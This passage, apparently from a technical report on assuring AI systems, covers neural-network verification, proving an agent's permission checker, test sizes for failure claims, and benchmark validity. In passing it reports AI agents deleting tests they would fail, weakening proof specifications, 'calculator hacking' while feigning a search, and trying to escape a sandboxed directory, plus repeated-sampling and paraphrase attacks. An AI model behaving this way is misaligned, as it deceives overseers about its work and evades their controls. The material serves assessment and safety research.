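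The number of cases can double with each unit, so 300 units give up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute and split a unit into its two cases only where those bounds are too loose. Many units need no splitting because their sums are always positive or always negative over the region in question. This strategy, called branch and bound, often works well, but its running time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

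### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

In 2017, a network with 300 units was hard to verify. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues tried to verify properties of 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network turns five numbers about the two aircraft into five scores, one for each possible turn advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex adapts the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it has to.

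Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 of these problems under a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Either result counts as success for the tool, but a counterexample shows that the network violates the property.

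The main track of the competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The share it settled varied widely across the 24 benchmarks, as its results on five of them show.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
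|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | Advisory scores obey set rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image leave the label alone | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image leave the label alone | 123 | 0 | 77 |
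| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Small changes to an image leave the label alone | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The small sentence classifiers account for almost a third of the problems, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 problems on a benchmark that the organisers built partly from problems it had previously failed to finish. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since the tool settled every VGGNet-16 problem but fewer than two-thirds of those on the far smaller transformers.

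Most of the image properties are also local, so a proof that a label stays the same under small changes to one photograph gives no guarantee for the next photograph. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the changes correspond to moving the camera by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The ACAS Xu properties are more useful to an engineer because they cover whole ranges of flight conditions.

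Verifiers are programs, and eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and the winner gave one. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the input that the tool has to supply, but tools supply nothing comparable when they report a proof. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. The scores alone don't show whether ACT is better at these networks or reported some proofs wrongly. The people who built the benchmark had removed most of the images for which an attack succeeds, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools.

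Many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to the limit may count as a counterexample under one implementation and not under another. A careful specification leaves a margin for these differences.

### How far this is from a language model

VGGNet-16 is about as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Today's leading language models are far larger. They are also harder to verify because a claim about a language model usually covers any text someone might type, while a claim about an image classifier may cover only small changes to one picture. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black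 box must, in the worst case, query all of them.

A verifier that uses the model's weights can avoid this, just as nobody had to try every pair of inputs to the small network above. But it has to bound the attention layers, which multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and the bounds get looser from layer to layer. Ladner and Althoff (2026) state in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. They instead verified a stand-in of the kind researchers often use to interpret language models, a simpler network trained to reproduce part of one layer with features that people can recognise. They replaced words in a sentence with synonyms, built a region around the resulting internal values, and proved limits on how far the stand-in can depart from the layer within that region.

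For GPT-2, the limits were fairly tight in early layers but so loose in later ones that the researchers doubt the interpretations mean much there. In one middle layer, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived the synonyms. The researchers could not carry the original region through the whole model, so they had to build a separate one for each layer, and no proof yet connects the results for different layers.

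The sentence classifiers in the competition show another way to work around the problem, which is to verify only part of the system. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if she is talking to a robot. The tools verify only the small network. Their proofs cover a box of numbers around some paraphrases, which may leave out other paraphrases and include points that correspond to no sentence. Even a complete set of proofs would therefore not show that the system always recognises the question.

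Even if someone solved all these technical problems and could verify any property of a language model, they would still have to specify which property to verify. "Harmless" has no agreed specification, and it is hard to see how a rule about output text alone could supply one. For example, an explanation of which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed protects most readers but helps a few to hurt somebody. An engineer could instead specify that a certain classifier must rate every answer as harmless, but the proof would then inherit the classifier's mistakes and would probably uncover outputs that fool it.

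The weights of the ACAS Xu networks are enough to prove that their scores stay below a threshold, without anyone explaining the networks in human terms. Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that testing is the only way to validate what a neural network does, because nobody can explain how the networks work. The ACAS Xu proof shows that this is wrong as a general statement.

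Sifakis's argument is much stronger where it concerns specifications. He distinguishes technical systems, such as chess programs and autopilots, whose correct outputs a mathematical rule can define, from non-technical ones, such as language models, whose outputs somebody has to interpret. He argues that even judging "Paris" to be the correct answer to a question about the capital of France depends on interpretation. A list of countries and capitals would be enough to check that answer, but no such list exists for whether a summary omits something a maintainer needs, so nobody can hope to prove Claim C. Sifakis's conclusion therefore holds in practice for the broad behaviour of today's language models, even though his general principle fails.

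### Where the faults lie in verified software

Ordinary software offers a longer record of how programs perform after parts of them have been formally verified. CompCert is a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the meaning of the source. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They found faults in every compiler they tested, including CompCert.

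The faults that made CompCert produce wrong code were in an early stage of the compiler that the proof did not then cover. Another problem came from the formal model of the processor, which set no limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so CompCert sometimes produced one too large for the space available. The developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject such numbers, and it did. The researchers found no bugs in the verified middle of CompCert, although they found bugs in that part of the other compilers. This is good evidence that the proof helped, because both kinds of compiler were tested on the same random programs.

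Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

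These studies suggest that an assessor should read the specification and then test the points where verified code meets everything else. Rereading a proof is a poor use of her time once a machine has checked it.

### Proving Claim B

Claim B is that the maintenance agent never writes outside its assigned directory. Proving this about the language model would be hopeless, but it is also unnecessary. The National Research Council advises developers to design software so that they can establish its critical properties by closely examining a small part and arguing that the rest cannot interfere. Here that part is the permission checker. The company gives the language model no direct way to write and routes every request through the checker.

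The proof then covers every request the model could make, whether it results from a mistake, a malicious instruction hidden in a bug report or a deliberate attempt to escape. The company can also replace the language model without redoing the proof, provided that the checker and its connections stay the same. Claims A and C must be reassessed for each new model, since it may resolve fewer tickets or write worse summaries.

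The specification is easy to get wrong. Suppose the assigned directory is /work/agent, and the engineer specifies that the checker permits a write only if the path begins with those characters. The path /work/agent/../payroll meets this specification, but the two dots lead out of the directory. The path /work/agent-old also meets it, but refers to a different directory. The agent could also create a link inside its directory to a file elsewhere, then write to the link. The engineer could correctly prove that the checker meets this specification, and the agent could still write outside its directory.

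The specification therefore has to concern the file that actually changes, after the operating system has followed all dots and links. It must also cover the moment between the check and the write, when another process could swap an ordinary file for a link. With that version proved, Claim B follows if several assumptions hold:

- The agent has no other way to write. If it runs the customer's test suite, the tests must be subject to the same checker.
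- The operating system follows paths and enforces refusals as the model describes.
- The administrator has assigned the directory that the customer intended.
- The program that runs is the one the engineer verified, correctly compiled and not modified since.
- The proof checker is sound, and the hardware does what its makers say it does.

The first assumption is the most doubtful, because software agents routinely start other programs, and each of these could bypass the checker. The company can test it by having its engineers try every way they can think of to write outside the directory. Tests are still necessary, but the proof reduces what they have to establish. Without it, the company would have to support its claim of "never" by sampling a language model's behaviour, and no finite number of runs could do that.

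Even then, the customer's build server could delete a shared file by running a script that the agent wrote, and no improvement to the proof would prevent that.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Wing, proposes extending the same approach from a directory to the world. The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect things outside it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

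The proof does not have to be about the large AI system itself. In one approach, the system produces a plan or a small controller along with a proof, and a simpler gatekeeper accepts only outputs with a valid proof. The permission checker applies the same principle to a directory instead of the world.

Critics object that nobody can verify the world model, because a proof connects one formal object to another and cannot show that either matches physical reality. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people lack models of biology or society detailed enough to support strong guarantees, and could not measure the starting conditions accurately even if they had them. The Warsaw accident illustrates the problem, since the world model there consisted of one false assumption about landing gear.

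Defenders of the proposal accept that the world model needs evidence from outside mathematics, but reply that the same is true in bridge design. An engineer allows for any gust of wind up to some strength, so she doesn't need to predict each one. A world model can likewise allow for a deliberately broad range of outcomes, which only has to include what actually happens. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with observations and switch the system to a safe fallback when they diverge.

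These replies work if people can bound what might happen and if a safe fallback exists. An industrial robot in a fenced cell meets both conditions, since engineers can measure its reach and it can usually stop. To verify that a chatbot's advice will harm nobody, the world model would have to include how millions of people might react. A model broad enough to be safe would include someone reacting badly to almost any advice, so the verifier could approve almost nothing. The objection is therefore much weaker when the framework is used for narrow engineering systems than when it is used as a general answer to the risks of AI.

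Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since funded work in this direction under the name Safeguarded AI. The competition results give some idea of what verifiers can already do when all three parts are present. One benchmark contains twelve networks for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each combines a controller, a model of the machine's behaviour and a certificate that the machine will stay within its limits. The tools must check the certificate for every state in a bounded space. The best tools settled all twelve cases, six of them by finding a counterexample.

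Another benchmark concerns the stability of a small flying drone. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs. However, to make the problem easier for the tools, the benchmark uses a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's equations of motion, so the proofs cover only that approximation. Extending them to a real drone would require measuring how far the approximation is from the drone's actual motion and adding a margin for the difference.

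### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs have always taken a lot of work, because experts had to write them line by line. Language models are starting to change this. Their unreliability matters less here than in most uses, because a proof assistant rejects an invalid proof no matter who or what wrote it. Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system, AlphaProof, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

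In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The sets of problems differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the languages. In *VERINA* (2025), Zhe Ye, Zhengxu Yan and colleagues also had models write the specifications. The best model got about half of the specifications right and, with one attempt per task, completed fewer than 5% of the proofs. Both studies used models from 2025, and current models would probably do better.

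AI has also begun to write the verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. Bak is also an author of the competition report, but the scoring was automatic. The result is impressive, but nobody has proved Vibecheck correct, so users still have to trust it when it reports that a property holds. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is for tools to output proofs that another program can check. Users would then have no reason to care whether a person or an AI had written the tool.

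As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. Suppose the company asks an AI to write a permission checker and to prove that whenever the checker permits a write, the file lies inside the assigned directory. A checker that refuses every request satisfies this specification. Someone has to notice that the specification must also require the checker to permit all legitimate writes. An AI might also make its task easier by weakening the specification or by adding an assumption that contains the conclusion. The customer can rely on the proof assistant to check the proof, but someone who understands what the customer wants should read the specification and the list of assumptions.

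## How much testing does a claim need?

Suppose the company tests its maintenance agent on 100 tickets and the agent resolves 85. That is above the 80% Claim A requires, but another 100 tickets might have given 79 or 90, so an assessor has to work out which true rates could plausibly have produced 85. We assume for now that the scorer makes no mistakes and that the test tickets measure what the claim is about.

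### Claim A with 100 tickets and with 500

A good tool for this is the Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate. If the agent resolves a share p̂ of n tickets, the two ends of the interval are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 85 tickets out of 100, the interval runs from about 76.7% to 90.7%. It includes rates below 80%, so the test does not support Claim A, though it does not refute it either. If the agent resolves 425 out of 500, which is also 85%, the interval runs from about 81.6% to 87.9%, and the test supports the claim.

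If the true rate were 80%, the share of tickets resolved in samples of 100 would typically vary by √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, which is called the standard error. The observed 85% is only 1.25 standard errors from 80%, which often happens by chance. With 500 tickets, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, so the same 85% is 2.8 standard errors away, which rarely happens by chance. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from that candidate rate. If an assessor used this procedure on many tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

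With 100 tickets, the company would have needed 88 successes to support Claim A. With an observed success rate of 85%, it needs about 250 tickets. The company should work out how many tickets it needs before testing, because a good product can easily fail a small test. If the agent's true success rate is 85%, a test with 100 tickets will support Claim A only about one time in four, compared with about four times in five for a test with 500.

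Many people use a simpler interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), a result about averages of many independent measurements. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) argues against it for language models because test sets are often small and their questions related. The simpler interval is least reliable near 0% and 100%. If the agent resolved all 100 tickets, it would run from 100% to 100%, implying certainty that the agent never fails, while the Wilson interval would run from 96.3% to 100%.

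### Tickets that resemble one another

Both formulas assume that the tickets are independent, which may not be true if the 500 tickets come from 50 software projects, ten from each. An agent that copes badly with one project's unusual build system may fail on all ten of that project's tickets. In the extreme case, where the agent always resolves either all or none of a project's tickets, the company has only 50 independent observations.

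Results from the same project are usually partly correlated. If each project contributes m tickets and the results within a project have a correlation of ρ, the 500 tickets provide about as much information as 500/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten tickets per project and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 135 independent tickets. The interval around 85% then starts at about 78%, so the results no longer support Claim A. Any correlation above about 0.11 would have this effect.

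The usual remedy is to compute clustered standard errors, which treat the project, rather than the ticket, as the independent unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to apply them to tests of language models. They can be more than three times as large as the naive standard errors people typically report, according to a summary of Miller's work in *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations. If the standard error triples, 500 tickets give only as much precision as about 56 independent ones.

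Repetition causes the same problem. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the company could run the agent ten times on each of 50 tickets and report 500 results. This would give a good estimate of how the agent does on those 50 tickets but add much less information about other tickets.

### Tests without a failure

Customers often care more about rare failures. Suppose one wants evidence that the agent deletes an inconvenient test, instead of repairing the code, on at most one ticket in 1,000. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tickets all pass without such a deletion is (1 − p)^n. The assessor needs n to be so large that, if p were as high as 1 in 1,000, a clean result would have at most a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

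n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 tickets, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. Dividing three by the rate gives a good approximation.

If one ticket fails, the assessor can still support the claim, but she needs to test more tickets. She has to find the n for which the chance of at most one failure, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1), is 0.05.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
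|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | About 6,300 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 | About 63,000 |

The company should choose its column before it starts testing. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure, and then adds 1,747 tests to reach the figure in the next column. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 tickets now has two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. That chance would rise further if the company kept extending the test after each failure.

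A test that allows no failures will also reject some good systems. An agent that deletes a test only once in 10,000 tickets is ten times better than the claim requires, but it has about a one in four chance of deleting at least one in 2,995 tickets and so failing. Larger tests that allow a few failures are better at distinguishing good systems from bad ones, but they cost more to run.

Claim B needed a proof because it rules out any write outside the agent's directory. Without one, 29,956 writes that all stayed inside the directory would show only that the agent probably writes outside it at most once in 10,000 writes. An agent that makes 1,000 writes a day could then still write outside its directory once every ten days.

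### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers often aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. To support this with 95% confidence, they would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years with one copy of the system.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers fix bugs, but they found that this also requires too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs, independently of each other, they will fail together only once in ten billion runs. However, different programmers may make the same mistakes in handling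 difficult inputs. Showing by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates would again require too many tests to be feasible.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone with no strong opinion beforehand should expect after many runs without a failure. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior, considering every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After n runs without a failure, her probability that the next n will also be free of failures is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), barely more than a half. If the agent has handled 2,995 tickets without a failure, she should therefore give only about even odds that it will handle the next 2,995 without one.

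This is consistent with the 95% confidence that the same tickets provide, because that confidence concerns a rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and at exactly that rate one would expect three failures in the next 2,995 tickets. A uniform prior is often too pessimistic for software that competent people have designed carefully, but then much of the confidence comes from knowledge of the design, and she needs evidence for that too. How to combine that knowledge with test results into a probability of failure is a separate problem.

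The National Research Council agrees that testing alone is rarely enough for high levels of dependability, and adds that even the largest test suites in typical use lack the necessary statistical significance. It still calls testing indispensable, even for software that has been proved correct. Testing exercises the whole system, while an analysis has to make assumptions about the machine the software runs on and the people who use it.

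Running many copies at once helps when the tolerable failure rate is low but not extremely low. The railway can tolerate at most one wrong "go" signal in 100 million hours. Checking this requires 300 million hours of operation, which would take one signal 34,000 years but all 10,000 signals about three and a half years. If the signals are tested in service, however, passengers bear the risk while the evidence accumulates.

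### How many miles must driverless cars drive?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Road crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. If deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

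Commercial fleets are now much larger than 100 cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, they would only have supported a claim of at most 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the rate for human drivers.

In January 2025, however, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the human figure of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of blame. If the assessor counts this death and no others, the necessary distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The claim must therefore include a definition of failure before anybody starts counting.

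Less severe crashes are more common, so an assessor can learn about them sooner. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found significantly fewer crashes with injuries. This is good evidence about injuries. To conclude that the cars also kill fewer people, an assessor must assume that the ratio of deaths to injuries is not much higher for driverless cars than for human drivers. This assumption is plausible, but software could fail in unfamiliar ways that are rare and unusually severe.

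### Ordinary use, updates and attackers

All these calculations require the tests to be independent draws from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs and situations in real use. Suppose the agent resolves 95% of simple tickets and 60% of difficult ones. If 70% of the test tickets are simple, it will resolve 84.5% overall. If only 40% of a customer's tickets are simple, it will resolve 74% of them. A larger test with 70% simple tickets would estimate the 84.5% rate more precisely, but would still overstate the rate for this customer.

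The system must also stay the same during testing. If the company replaces the language model after 2,000 clean tickets, it can't add 995 tickets with the new model and claim a rate of 1 in 1,000. The old results may still be relevant if the change is small, but somebody has to argue for that. Driverless fleets have the same problem, because their operators update the software while the fleets are still accumulating miles.

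An attacker breaks the first assumption by looking for inputs that cause failures instead of drawing them from ordinary use. Even an unskilled attacker benefits from repetition. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 29,956 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The assessor needed the same number of clean tests to support that rate.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several small language models 313 harmful requests without special tricks. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

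Skilled attackers also change their wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low for another.

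Repeated attempts can change which attack is more dangerous. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method that succeeded less often on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Using 100 attempts per request, they could forecast fairly accurately how many requests would yield a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts. But such a forecast applies only to the attack method tested, and an attacker may invent another.

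A claim that a system withstands attackers therefore calls for a search for failures rather than a random sample. Skilled people, often with automated tools, spend a stated amount of effort trying to make the system fail. The claim should specify what access the attackers have and how many attempts they may make. A search that finds no failures shows only that this much effort was not enough to find one, and no search estimates how often ordinary users will meet a problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search may find failures too rare to come up in practice and may miss others because the testers looked in the wrong place.

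### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures from a much smaller sample. They estimate the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, which is informative even if no harmful answer has appeared yet, whereas an ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

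For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460 (an exponent of about 2.7), and the worst in 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.

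They tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, usually measuring the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful text. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

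A factor of ten is a wide margin for an assessor deciding whether a claim is true. If the forecast is 1 in 10,000, the true value could easily be 1 in 1,000. The method is more useful as a warning that a problem is likely to appear as use grows.

Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source and did not test what happens when the queries change or attackers adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method can fail even without such a change. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million is particularly dangerous. A test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. The line fitted to the test results then reflects only the ordinary prompts and underestimates the risk.

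They applied the forecast to real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset, measuring the probability that the model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. Jones and colleagues report better results, possibly because one model generated all their queries for each substance from one instruction, making the queries more alike than real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this cut the forecast's squared error to about a third in a small model. They warn that this training may lower a model's measured risk without making it safer.

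Angell and colleagues address an earlier step, estimating the tiny probability that a single query produces a harmful answer. They alter the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need ten to twenty times as many samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a customer usually cannot apply it to a commercial product.

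Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to match the operational profile directly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. The rates they forecast this way were generally within a factor of two to five of the new model's true rates after release.

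For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation did better than this assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, and nobody knows before release which categories will change.

Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the measured rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They calculate that with a perfect simulation of the real environment, no category's error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5.

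Even a perfect simulation could miss rare failures if it were too small. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. It would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

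## Do the tests measure what the claim says?

The calculations for Claim A assumed that the scorer makes no mistakes and that the test tickets measure what the claim is about. If either assumption is false, a larger test makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the error. The second assumption concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed to check tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

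Suppose the agent's repairs pass the automatic checks on 425 of 500 tickets. An assessor has to make three inferences to get from this score to Claim A, and each can be wrong.

| Inference | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From score to task | A repair passes the checks only if it resolves the ticket, and always if it does. | The checks reject a correct repair, or the agent deletes a check that its repair would fail. |
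| From task to property | The tickets represent the named class, and resolving them takes the ability in question. | The agent saw the original repairs during training and repeats them. |
| From property to claim | The agent shows the same ability under the conditions in the claim. | The customer's engineers write much vaguer tickets than the testers did. |

### How researchers justify their benchmarks

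In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers support these inferences. They began with 46,114 papers published no later than 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From those, 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. For each paper, one expert then answered a fixed list of questions.

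Most of the papers (78%) defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took at least some tasks from easily available data, which can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well on it may still fail with larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

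The reviewers recommend that researchers define the property and measure its parts separately, control for other skills that the tasks require, choose representative tasks, and report the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They also recommend checking whether models have already seen the tasks, comparing models statistically, analysing the errors, and arguing explicitly that the benchmark is valid. Controlling for other skills would matter in a test of Claim A if the agent had to submit each repair in an unusual file format, because an agent that fixed the defect but got the format wrong would fail. The assessor could check for this by letting the agent try the format again.

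The percentages are rough. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. It records whether authors argued that a benchmark was valid, but such an argument doesn't guarantee that the benchmark works.

### Two faulty tests of software repair

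SWE-bench Verified is close to the test the company would need for Claim A. It has 500 problems, each based on a real report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the original repair. Its own repair must pass hidden tests, which check that the reported problem is resolved and that everything else still works. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 from an older set of problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI dropped those with faults.

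Many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not ask for. In one case, the tests covered three issues that a programmer had fixed at once, but the model saw the description of only one.

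The 59.4% is a share of the problems the auditors checked, which were only those o3 had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest repair could pass the tests for those 82, a model could score at most about 84% by skill alone. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave little room to measure further improvement.

Tests that accept wrong repairs are harder to find this way, because the wrong repairs are counted as successes. Other faults also push scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had information about the parameter from the project's later releases. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. All three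 could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems, which suggests that their training data included those problems.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

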